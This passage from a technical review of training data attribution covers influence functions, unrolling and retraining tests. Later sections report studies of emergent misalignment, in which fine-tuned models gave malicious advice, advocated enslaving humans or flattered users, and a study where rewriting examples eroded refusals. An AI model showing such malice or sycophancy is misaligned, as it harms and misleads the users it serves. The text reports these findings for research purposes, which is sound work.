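Li and colleagues mostly judged the methods by whether they found examples of the expected type, not by removing those examples and retraining. An example of the right type could still have little effect. This is less of a concern for the harmful data, because fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left Llama 2 almost completely safe. The team also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected, and those chosen by representation similarity gave better results for emotions and grammar.

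The tests covered fine-tuning on at most about 1,000 examples and didn't include EK-FAC or pretraining data, so they don't directly contradict the 2023 study. Researchers have since run removal tests on the pretraining data of small models. The fine-tuning results are more relevant to post-training, where a search for the demonstrations behind a caring reply might return harmless-looking examples with a similar layout. That error would make the reply seem to come from surface matching, though only in the loose sense of a shared format.

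### Retraining gives a different model each time

Even a perfect influence score couldn't predict the result of one retraining run. Training starts from random parameters and usually processes the data in random order, so the same dataset can produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each run as a draw from a probability distribution and ask how removing a training example changes that distribution.

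On this view, removing a single example is a valid but noisy test. Suppose the answer's log-probability varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing a document lowers the average by 0.001. For that difference to be twice its standard error, one would need about 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it, which is impractical for a large language model.

Noise in the retraining also limits how well any method can score. If half of the variance in the retrained models' answers is random, even a perfect prediction of the average would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the results. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that every query in such a test uses the same training runs, so the errors for different queries are related and testing more queries doesn't average them out. The attribution scores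 can also vary randomly, for instance with the particular model analyzed, so researchers commonly average several sets of scores.

A training example can also affect how much a model's predictions vary between training runs without changing their average. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions much less consistent. Similarly, a document might make the probability of a caring reply more consistent between runs without raising its average, and an ordinary influence score would not show this effect.

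Because training varies randomly from run to run, a claim about one assistant may not hold for others trained on the same data. A theme that dominates the ranking for one model might be absent from another's, even if both give the same reply. This randomness is not evidence for either explanation of a caring reply.

### Documents that repeat one another

Removing one document changes little when many others teach the same thing. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that most attribution methods estimate the effect of a whole group by adding up its members' scores. For a group of documents that teach the same thing, this sum can be far too small.

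Suppose a comforting sentence appears in n training documents and the log-probability of the model using it is −5 · 2^(−n/10). With no copies the log-probability is −5, and with 100 copies it is about −0.005. Removing one of the 100 lowers it by roughly 0.00035, which is that copy's influence score. Adding up the scores of all 100 copies predicts a drop of 0.035, but removing them all lowers the log-probability by about 5, more than 140 times the predicted drop.

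In their 2022 experiments, Bae, Ng and their coauthors found a related problem in a digit classifier, where the linearization error increased sharply as they removed more of the training data. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) therefore checks its group estimates against the full, curved version of the proximal Bregman response. Basu and colleagues had also suggested testing groups when single examples have effects too small to measure.

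Redundancy probably biases an influence ranking toward themes. Helpline pages repeat certain phrases almost word for word, while stories about looking after a neighbor differ in their details. Each page could therefore have almost no influence even if the pages as a group were responsible for the reply. The bias could also run toward phrases, since thousands of different stories can make the same idea redundant. Testing this would require retraining once without all the pages that contain the phrase and once without all the stories that share the theme.

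### Following the training run

Unrolling follows the steps that training took, so it doesn't need to assume a unique minimum. Suppose a document gets slightly more weight in the one step where the model trains on it. This gives the parameters an extra push, and every later step changes that push. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each later step multiplies the push by 1 − ηh along a direction with curvature h.

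In the two-document example with η = 0.1, timing matters because each later step multiplies document A's push by 0.2 and document B's by 0.9.

| When the model trains on the document | Effect of A (shared wording) | Effect of B (shared theme) |
|---|---|---|
| At the last step | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| One step earlier | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Ten steps before the end | almost 0 | 0.07 |
| At every step of a long run | 0.50 | 2.00 |

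The last row gives the same scores as the influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved more generally that unrolling converges to influence functions after enough training, except for movement along completely flat directions. The proof requires a shrinking learning rate and steady convergence to a minimum. On a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 90 percent late in training. Large language models may not train long enough for this result to apply.

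If wording lies along strongly constrained directions, as in the example, an influence function would understate the influence of phrases that appeared late in training. Post-training comes last, so this would bias a ranking toward themes. If themes lie along those directions instead, the ranking would be biased toward wording.

Exact unrolling requires the parameters from every training step. SOURCE, a method from the 2024 paper on unrolling, divides training into a few segments and uses EK-FAC to approximate what happened in each. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains its main assumption, that gradients and curvature stay statistically the same within a segment. In its developers' tests, which used six checkpoints, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods, especially for networks that had not converged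 or that had trained in several stages. An assistant fits both descriptions, and SOURCE can treat its pretraining and post-training as separate segments, whereas an influence function treats the final parameters as optimal for all the data.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) computed the derivative through training exactly. They fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that only the dataset could change the result. They then removed a random 1 percent of the examples and retrained. For an image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing.

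This is the best evidence that small changes to a training set have predictable effects on a network, and that much of the error in ordinary influence scores comes from approximating the training run. However, the predictions became less accurate when the team removed up to 20 percent of the data. Removing a random 1 percent also leaves nearly all copies of a repeated phrase in place, so the result doesn't resolve the problem of redundancy. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, which is practical for fine-tuning but not for pretraining a large model. MAGIC also requires a smooth training procedure, in which small changes to the data don't cause erratic changes in the outcome.

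*Stagewise attribution* measures a document's influence at several points during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) predicted that this influence could peak sharply or change sign as a model enters a new stage of learning. It confirmed the prediction in a toy model that learned a hierarchy of categories, and found changes in influence in language models that coincided with known stages of development. A phrase could therefore be influential while a model is learning to imitate comforting text, and less so once the model has learned something more general. Scores from the finished model would show only the later pattern, so themes would seem to have played a larger role in training than they did.

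In reinforcement learning, the model trains on responses it generated itself, so changing one early example can change the later training data. None of these methods was designed to handle this. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that attribution should include this indirect effect, and that a calculation on a fixed record of the data leaves it out. For example, a caring demonstration could have a small direct effect on an assistant but still lead it to generate, and then learn from, many more caring replies.

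### Rewriting influential examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The researchers selected the top 2.5 percent and the bottom 2.5 percent of examples for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses, and retrained with the data in the same order each time.

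Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to what the scores predicted. Rewriting the responses in the examples worked much better. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model originally abstained on 46.9 percent of unanswerable questions. This rose to 63.3 percent when the researchers replaced the responses in the bottom-ranked examples with abstentions, to 59.7 percent when they used the top-ranked examples, and to only 50.2 percent when they used random ones. On the smallest model, the examples EK-FAC selected also had a larger lasting effect than those selected by TRAK or gradient similarity.

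The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. OLMo 2 initially scored 84.1 percent on the HarmBench safety benchmark. Doubling the weight of examples that supposedly encouraged refusal lowered the score to 81.6 percent, while doubling the weight of those that supposedly discouraged it raised the score to 86.3 percent. Rewriting the top-ranked responses to comply lowered the score to 41.6 percent, compared with 63.1 percent when random responses were rewritten. The choice of examples mattered much less on another benchmark, where rewriting top-ranked responses gave a score of 33.4 percent and rewriting random ones gave 34.6 percent.

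The researchers acknowledge that these results don't test the influence prediction, because rewriting an example changes its gradient. One possible explanation for the contrast is that deleting a few examples leaves many similar ones, while rewriting them adds information that the rest of the data may lack. The experiment still shows that the ranking identifies places where new training text would have a large effect on behavior.

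As with the chatbot script in the shutdown query's list, the ranking identified the right topic more reliably than the right attitude. One prompt from the supposedly helpful end asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declined because she is fictional. One from the supposedly harmful end asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?", and the response compared them anyway. On the researchers' internal measure of unanswerability, examples from both ends scored well above the training-data average. A search for the sources of a caring reply could return one demonstration that comforts a lonely user and another that dismisses one, and the sign of the score would not reliably show which demonstration had encouraged the reply.

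## Removing known material from small models: the 2026 controlled tests

When an odd document ranks near the top of an influence list, it is hard to tell whether the method made a mistake or the document mattered unless researchers already know which documents taught the behavior. Two studies from late 2026 avoided this problem by testing mostly grammar, where the likely sources are easy to find. A model that prefers "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself" probably learned this from sentences with words like "himself", and researchers can delete those sentences and retrain the model.

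*Under the Influence* tests whether the sentences ranked most influential have the property that a behavior depends on. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tests whether deleting the influential sentences that lack this property changes what the model learns.

### Isolate, verify, recover

*Under the Influence* tested whether training sentences with a given property taught a model that property. It trained two models from the same starting parameters, a full model on all the text and a filtered model on only the sentences without the property. It kept the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then ranked the training sentences by their influence on those questions and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

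They did this for four grammatical properties and for facts about the world. The models used the GPT-2 architecture, with 125 million parameters for the shorter training runs and 356 million for the longer ones. The runs ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each test, they ranked about 5 million sentences using gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, with BM25 for comparison. They chose K-FAC over the newer EK-FAC because EK-FAC's correction made almost no difference in a smaller check (56.1 percent of the top ten sentences had the property, compared with 55.9 percent).

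Each grammar question is a minimal pair, two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. The researchers ranked each training sentence d by the difference between its two influence scores:

ΔI(d) = I(d, s⁺) − I(d, s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the correct sentence and s⁻ the incorrect one. Suppose a training sentence about a boy who broke his arm scores 0.30 for "The boy hurt himself" and 0.29 for "The boy hurt herself". Another, about a king who crowned himself, scores 0.12 and 0.02. The broken-arm sentence has the higher ordinary score, but its difference is only 0.01, compared with 0.10 for the king sentence. Subtracting cancels whatever makes both versions more likely, such as the topic of injuries.

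The table gives results for the longest training runs. The last column is for the influence method that did best on each property.

| Property | Example | Full model's accuracy | Filtered model's accuracy | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words that need a negation or question | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
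| Question word next to its noun | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, from freely licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Guessing would give 50 percent on the grammar questions and almost zero on the facts. For three of the grammatical properties, deleting the sentences lowered accuracy to about chance or below, so the verification step worked. It worked less well for "there", probably because the filter missed 22 percent of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample. The team trained only one pair of models per setting, so small differences may be due to chance. For example, in the shortest run, deleting all the reflexives raised accuracy on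 reflexives by 3.6 points.

Verification by removal mostly failed for facts. The researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both of a fact's names, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one if that name was fairly rare. The model trained on unfiltered Wikipedia answered correctly on 659 of the facts that its training text supported, and the filtered model still answered correctly on 398 of them. The filtered model also got 158 others right that the unfiltered model had missed. The researchers suggest that deleting "Warsaw" removed a plausible wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

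Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented facts, some of them about new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. But an invented function lacks the background of loosely related writing that a real fact or a value has. Their benchmark is therefore better for finding errors in a method than for studying how a model learns from scattered evidence.

### What the top-ranked sentences contained

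The influence methods clearly did better than chance. With the best method, about a quarter to a third of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a particular fact, which a randomly chosen sentence would almost never do. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues designed for tracing facts, did best on facts. Gradient similarity was usually the weakest, although it beat TrackStar on question words by 37 percent to 15 percent.

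BM25 does very well when the property being tested is a word, but poorly when it is a relation between words. It found reflexives perfectly, while K-FAC scored only 30 percent. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so subtracting their BM25 scores leaves a search for "himself", and every sentence with that word has the property. The same subtraction made BM25 worse on facts. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves a search for "France", which mostly finds sentences that don't mention Paris.

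The sentences K-FAC found with the right property usually repeated the query's wording. In the longest run, 96 percent of the reflexive sentences it found contained the same reflexive as the query, and 3.5 percent contained a different one. For words like "anymore" and "ever", which need a negation or question, 79 percent of the sentences repeated the query's word. If the models had learned a single rule for all reflexives, one might expect "themselves" to help with "himself" more often. The subtraction may explain part of the pattern, since it penalizes sentences that contain the wrong answer's reflexive.

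Most of the top-ranked sentences without the property were still related to it. One of the researchers' examples is "the boy hurt his knee", which could support "the boy hurt himself" because both connect "boy" with a masculine pronoun. Similarly, a sentence with a negation but no "anymore" could help a model use "anymore".

For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten results mentioned only one of the two names and 19 percent mentioned both. A few stated the same relation for something else, such as the capital of Germany. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22 percent of the top ten, and most of these mentioned a correct name, so they are also counted above. The researchers attribute the fragments to the length correction that helped TrackStar avoid long, repetitive pages, because it also gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very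 short text.

Most published influence lists, including those from the 2023 Anthropic study, rank documents by their influence on the answer alone. When the researchers ranked sentences this way, the results for "there", question words and facts changed little, but for reflexives and words like "anymore" they found far fewer sentences with the property. An ordinary list can miss the property that makes an answer correct because its scores also depend on everything else in the answer. For a caring reply, the equivalent comparison would be with an indifferent reply of the same length and layout.

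### Deleting influential sentences that lack the property

People are good at finding connections after the fact, so the sentence about the boy's knee may only look relevant. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tests whether sentences like it affect learning. The researchers trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they used hand-written rules to find direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the phenomenon. They classed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the training text, as indirect evidence.

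They ranked the sentences with EK-FAC, using several hundred minimal pairs at once instead of a separate ranking for each pair. If m is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The pair's gradient is multiplied by σ(−m), which is 0.5 when the model has no preference and about 0.05 when m is 3. The ranking therefore gives most weight to pairs that are difficult for the model. Combining many pairs reduces the effect of any one sentence's topic or vocabulary.

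The researchers then retrained each model without the indirect evidence, keeping the same starting parameters and data order, and tested it on other minimal pairs. For comparison, they deleted either 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency or the 60,000 with the highest BM25 scores. In total, they retrained 270 models. The table shows six of the phenomena, with accuracy averaged over the five models.

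| Phenomenon | Nothing deleted | Random sentences deleted | Highest BM25 scores deleted | Indirect evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This sketch", not "this sketches" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Passive verbs | 86.9% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| "Only" with "ever" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| Reflexives after a relative clause | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |
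| Questions with "ever" | 31.0% | 33.0% | 22.8% | 3.7% |

Deleting the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than deleting random sentences for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The additional drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the sentences with the highest BM25 scores usually had little effect. Deleting a phenomenon's indirect evidence mainly affected that phenomenon, lowering accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3.

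These results are much clearer than those in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, where deleting the top 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples had weak and inconsistent effects. The grammar study combined hundreds of contrasting pairs to produce its ranking, and it trained its models from scratch, so no earlier training could make up for the removed material. Either difference could explain the clearer results.

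The largest drops call for caution. An accuracy of 6.3 percent is far below chance, so the retrained models consistently preferred the wrong sentence, which forgetting the rule would not explain by itself. The researchers had deleted sentences that favored the correct versions, so the remaining text may have favored the incorrect ones. The drops were generally larger for phenomena that the models had barely learned, and the researchers acknowledge that in those cases they may have shifted a preference for certain sentence templates rather than removed knowledge of grammar.

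Five phenomena had enough direct evidence for the researchers to delete 60,000 sentences of it as well, and this always lowered accuracy less than deleting the indirect evidence. For verbs separated from their subject by a relative clause, accuracy was 69.1 percent without 87 percent of the direct evidence and 64.2 percent without the indirect evidence. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the researchers chose the indirect evidence by influence and the direct evidence at random. It still suggests that the models depended less on direct examples than one might assume.

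### Why a theme in the top documents can mislead

Sentences like "the boy hurt his knee" help a model predict "himself" because "his" agrees with "boy". Someone who read ten such sentences and had to say what they have in common might naturally answer "injuries", a real theme that has little to do with why the sentences were influential.

The same could happen with the shutdown query. The story of the man in the desert may have been influential because it is about survival, or because it contributed something narrower, such as how a speaker in trouble tries to get an answer. A document about loneliness might make a caring reply more likely if the model learned from it that advice often follows a confession. To find out, one would have to delete or change the feature and retrain the model, as the grammar studies did.

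A missing theme can be just as misleading, because a model could build a caring reply from documents about tiredness, visits and good manners, none of which is about caring for a lonely person. In the Wikipedia model, most of the sentences that ranked highest for a fact didn't state it.

The share of direct evidence also depends on the length of the list. For quantifiers after "there", direct evidence made up 90 percent of the 100 most influential sentences but only 15 percent of the top 60,000. Across the 15 phenomena, its median share of the top 60,000 was 5.7 percent. Someone who read only the top 100 sentences for "there" would conclude that the model learned almost entirely from direct examples. The lists in the 2023 study usually have ten passages or fewer.

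The researchers also measured what the indirect evidence had in common with each phenomenon. Its average BM25 score for word overlap was only 15 to 33 percent higher than that of random sentences. Its grammatical structure was a better match. For the 11 phenomena that allowed this comparison, the indirect evidence partly met the filters' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was influential for reflexives after a relative clause, even though it has no relative clause.

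This counts against a simple form of surface matching, but not every form. BM25 gives little weight to common words, so it could easily miss a match on "themselves", which also appears in that phenomenon's test sentences. Some of the evidence classed as indirect is actually direct evidence that the filter missed. For example, a sentence ending in "those products" counted as indirect only because "products" wasn't on the filter's list of nouns. The researchers didn't check a sample by hand, so nobody knows how common such errors are.

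### What carries over to larger models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues reported that influential text was related by shared words for their smallest model but by theme for their largest. *Under the Influence* cites the study as evidence that influence scores mainly reflect surface features rather than meaning, which describes only part of that result. In its limitations section, the paper acknowledges that influential text seems to become more abstract as models get larger.

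The largest model in the new study has 356 million parameters, less than half as many as the smallest Anthropic model. Based on the 2023 study, one would expect frequent word matches at that size, so the new results neither support nor undermine its claim about large models. Within the new study, K-FAC found somewhat more varied examples of "there" and reflexives at 5.6 billion tokens than at 1.3 billion, but not of question words or words like "anymore".

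To score many queries at once, Grosse and colleagues simplified each query's gradient in their 2023 study. The newer team tried a similar shortcut on 16 minimal pairs per grammatical property and compared the rankings with those from its other versions of K-FAC and EK-FAC. The rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.75, while the other versions correlated with one another at 0.90 or above. The shortcut still found nearly as many sentences with the property, at most 6 percentage points fewer than the best version. This suggests that two rankings can be about equally relevant on average and still order particular documents differently, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single passage in the 2023 rankings.

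There is some evidence that small models are good guides to larger ones. Khaddaj and colleagues found that when the training set changes, a small model's losses can rise and fall with a larger model's, even when the small model does no better than guessing on the task. On individual test examples, the agreement was high for most of a commonsense benchmark but weaker for a set of factual questions. If that pattern holds for attribution, the grammar results should carry over to larger models better than the results for facts. The researchers tested attribution itself only on images.

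*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that scores from a stand-in model can remain useful when the target model has a different number of parameters but a similar architecture. It also found that attribution can be informative before training begins. An untrained network has learned no concepts, so its scores must come from the texts and the architecture. Agreement between a small model's ranking and a large one's could therefore partly reflect similarities between texts rather than something both models learned.

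Applying the isolate–verify–recover design to a value would be harder than training larger models. The design requires a property that a filter can find and that the model learns from particular examples rather than from combinations of many. Reflexives meet the filtering requirement because English has only a few of them. No short list of words identifies care for other people, and a filter broad enough to catch it would remove a large part of ordinary writing. The researchers had a milder version of this problem with common names like Europe, and they didn't delete every mention because that would have changed the training text too much for a fair comparison. Fine-tuning data is easier to work with, since the person who assembles it can know which examples show the behavior and leave them out.

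## Which fine-tuning examples spread bad character

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that researchers can remove part of one, retrain the model and see whether its character changes. In 2026 several teams did this with bad traits such as malice and flattery. Bad traits are convenient to study because a normal assistant rarely shows them, so researchers can easily tell when training has introduced one.

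Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trace its discovery to a 2025 experiment in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began to advocate enslaving humans and give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or financial advice has the same effect. A common explanation is that the model learned about many kinds of character during pretraining, and that the bad examples strengthen a villainous one.

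### Ranking 5,900 pieces of bad advice

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* whether all bad examples contribute equally to spreading bad character. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. In one, a digital strategist asks about courses, and the assistant recommends posting on social media at random and avoiding formal education.

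The team then asked the model 44 questions about everyday problems, safety emergencies and its opinions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. They sampled ten answers to each question and had another language model score every answer from 0 to 9, with scores below 3 counted as misaligned. Fewer than 5 percent of the answers were misaligned before the fine-tuning, and about 45 percent were afterwards.

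To find the examples responsible, the team combined all the answers into one query. If s is an answer's score and m is the average score for the same question, the quantity f in the influence formula becomes

f(θ) = Σ (m − s) · log p(answer | question)

where the sum runs over every answer to every question. Suppose a question has two answers, scored 1 and 7. The average is 4, so their weights are 3 and −3. A training example that raises the log-probability of both answers by 0.02, perhaps because it is in plain English, contributes 0.06 − 0.06 = 0. An example that raises the bad answer by 0.02 and lowers the good one by 0.01 contributes 0.09. This does for misalignment what subtracting the ungrammatical sentence did in the grammar studies.

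The team ranked the examples with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of them and retrained. It repeated each condition 12 times, with four random starting points and three data orders.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Removing a random fifth of the examples did little, so the amount of bad advice wasn't what mattered. Removing the least influential examples made the model more misaligned, so they seem to dilute the effect of the rest. But when the team trained separately on different tenths of the data, even the least influential tenth still produced misalignment, at a rate about 20 percentage points below that of a random tenth. The most influential tenth was about 20 points above it. The tenths in between mostly followed the predicted order, which is good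 evidence that the scores are informative throughout the ranking and not just at its ends.

EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity, which fits Li and colleagues' argument about fine-tuning that trains few parameters. Both methods were more useful here than in Li and colleagues' tests, perhaps because Paulo and colleagues contrasted hundreds of good and bad answers instead of using single answers as queries.

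Part of the effect may come from how well the model learned to give bad career advice. After training on only the least influential fifth of the examples, it gave bad career advice slightly less than 80 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent after training on all of them. Some examples may spread bad character simply because they teach the narrow task faster. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) argues that claims about which data misalign a model often overlook basic settings such as the learning rate. This problem affects comparisons between datasets more than the removal test, where the settings stayed the same.

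### Influential examples are not simply the most harmful ones

To test whether the worst advice causes the most misalignment, Paulo and colleagues ranked the same examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and replies. Removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful didn't significantly change the misalignment rate, and removing the fifth it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47 percent.

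Ranking the examples with WildGuard was hard because it classed them all as unsafe, so the team had to rank them by its degree of confidence. The researchers therefore also tested a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly. Given a random good example and a random bad one, it ranked the bad one as more harmful 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 91.71 percent for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's, even though fewer of them were bad, so some bad examples must contribute much more to misalignment than others.

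The researchers looked for what these examples have in common and didn't find a convincing answer. An example's length and training loss predicted little about its influence. They also had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Influence correlated moderately with overconfidence and wrongness, but choosing training data by any of these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence.

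The printed examples suggest that wording may partly explain which replies are most influential. Six of the ten most influential replies contain "solely", "only" or "exclusively". One, for example, tells a landscaper to rely "solely on your natural instincts". None of the ten least influential replies contains any of these words, and several are hedged and almost reasonable. One suggests that a business analyst who wants to move into sales could read about negotiation and practice pitches with friends.

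The ten least influential examples also include the only one in which a user mentions their health. An engineer says that remote work is affecting their mental health, and the assistant denies that suitable well-being programs exist and suggests more technical courses. This reply disregards the user's welfare more plainly than most of the influential ones do. The examples don't seem to be ranked by how little the assistant cares about the user, though twenty are too few to be sure.

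### What transfers between questions and between models

Paulo and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned model had learned a separate bad habit for each kind of question, in which case different training examples should influence each kind. They scored the training examples using one group of questions and measured misalignment on the others. The rankings transferred well. For instance, scores based on the model's opinions about humans and AI also identified the examples that led to dangerous safety advice. Using questions of the matching type gave only a slight advantage.

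The rankings transferred less well between models. The team fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of several sizes on the same datasets, and all of them became misaligned. For automotive advice, most pairs of models had a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.6, but for career and educational advice some pairs had a negative correlation. Two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation doesn't explain most of the disagreement. A model's own scores were generally the best guide to which examples to remove. Scores from other models still helped, but those from the same family had no clear advantage over those from a different family.

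Different models could therefore develop the same bad character from different examples. This limits what an influence ranking can establish about an assistant whose developer hasn't released its weights, since a ranking from a stand-in model may identify the wrong examples.

### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

Paulo and colleagues needed hundreds of scored answers to cancel out features unrelated to misalignment. A query with a single answer can't cancel them out, because few of the answer's tokens may express the trait of interest.

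Suppose ten of an answer's 100 tokens show malice. A document that raises the log-probability of each of the other 90 by 0.001 has a total effect of 0.09, while one that raises the log-probability of each malicious token by 0.005 has a total effect of 0.05. The first document ranks higher, even though it has no bearing on malice.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) report that a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions recommended a black-market weapon to a user who wanted revenge. The reply also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom-of-speech law. The team grouped the training data with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activations into many features, some of which have a recognizable meaning. Ordinary influence scores ranked features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest.

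Their alternative replaces the answer in the formula with an internal direction, such as a persona vector, which is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers can find one by averaging the activations on text that shows the trait and subtracting the average on text that doesn't. Write v for this direction and a(x) for the activations at one layer when the model processes a text x. The quantity f becomes the strength of the trait in those activations,

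f(θ) = v · a(x)

and the influence of document d is

I(d) = −∇(v · a(x))ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d, θ₀)

The rest of the formula is unchanged. The score now estimates how much giving the document more weight would strengthen the trait while the model processes x, whether or not it would make the exact words of x more likely.

For the revenge query, this version ranked features for historical oppression, conspiracy theories, criminality and criticism of society highest. This list looks better, which is encouraging, but a query built from an "evil" direction is bound to favor text that resembles evil. The list is therefore weak evidence by itself, and retraining is the more important test.

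### How the formula reduces to a projection

Calculating a gradient for every training example is slow. Kowal and colleagues show that simplifying the formula enough yields two much faster methods.

Let Jₓ be the matrix of derivatives of the activations on x with respect to the parameters, and J_d the same matrix for the training document. By the chain rule, the gradient of the trait's strength is Jₓᵀv. The gradient of the document's loss is J_dᵀg, where g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the activations. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix leaves

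I(d) ≈ −vᵀ · Jₓ · J_dᵀ · g

The product Jₓ · J_dᵀ expresses how far a change in the parameters that affects one text also affects the other. Replacing it with the identity matrix as well gives

I(d) ≈ −vᵀ · g

The vector −g points in the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training text more likely. One can estimate that movement by comparing the activations on the training response y with those on the response y′ that the model would write itself. For a prompt p, this gives the projection difference:

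vᵀ · [a(p, y) − a(p, y′)]

The other method, the vector filter, keeps only the first term, vᵀ · a(p, y), and so avoids generating a response for every prompt.

The second term can change which training responses rank highest. Suppose one training response has a flattery score of 3.0 along v, and the model's own response would score 2.9. Another training response scores 2.0, and the model's own would score 0.1. The vector filter ranks the first training response higher, at 3.0 to 2.0. The projection difference subtracts the model's own score, so it ranks the second higher, at 1.9 to 0.1, because that response would teach the model more flattery.

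Kowal and colleagues call these methods first-order approximations, which is a little generous. Setting two matrices equal to the identity is a substantial simplification, and the last step relies on a rough resemblance between a gradient and a difference in activations. The simplifications also remove x from the formula, so the fast methods can't detect whether training on a math problem would affect an answer about revenge. They measure whether a training example displays the trait, not whether training on it would cause the trait.

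### Results for malice, flattery and ordinary conversations

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to math problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models on these datasets, removed different portions of the data and retrained. A language model then rated the models' answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user.

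For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence separated helpful from harmful training examples better than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while training on only the small part of it ranked most influential gave a score of around 10.

The fast methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on incorrect math solutions. This is expected, because the filter detects displays of a trait and an arithmetic mistake doesn't display evil. The failure also means that the math examples affected the evil trait in a way that didn't show up in their activations. Gradient-based methods still found some of these examples.

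For sycophancy in Qwen, both Concept Influence and the projection difference beat influence functions on every dataset. The projection difference was best for opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so it helped to subtract what the model would have written anyway. This subtraction should matter even more for caring replies, which an assistant usually gives without further training.

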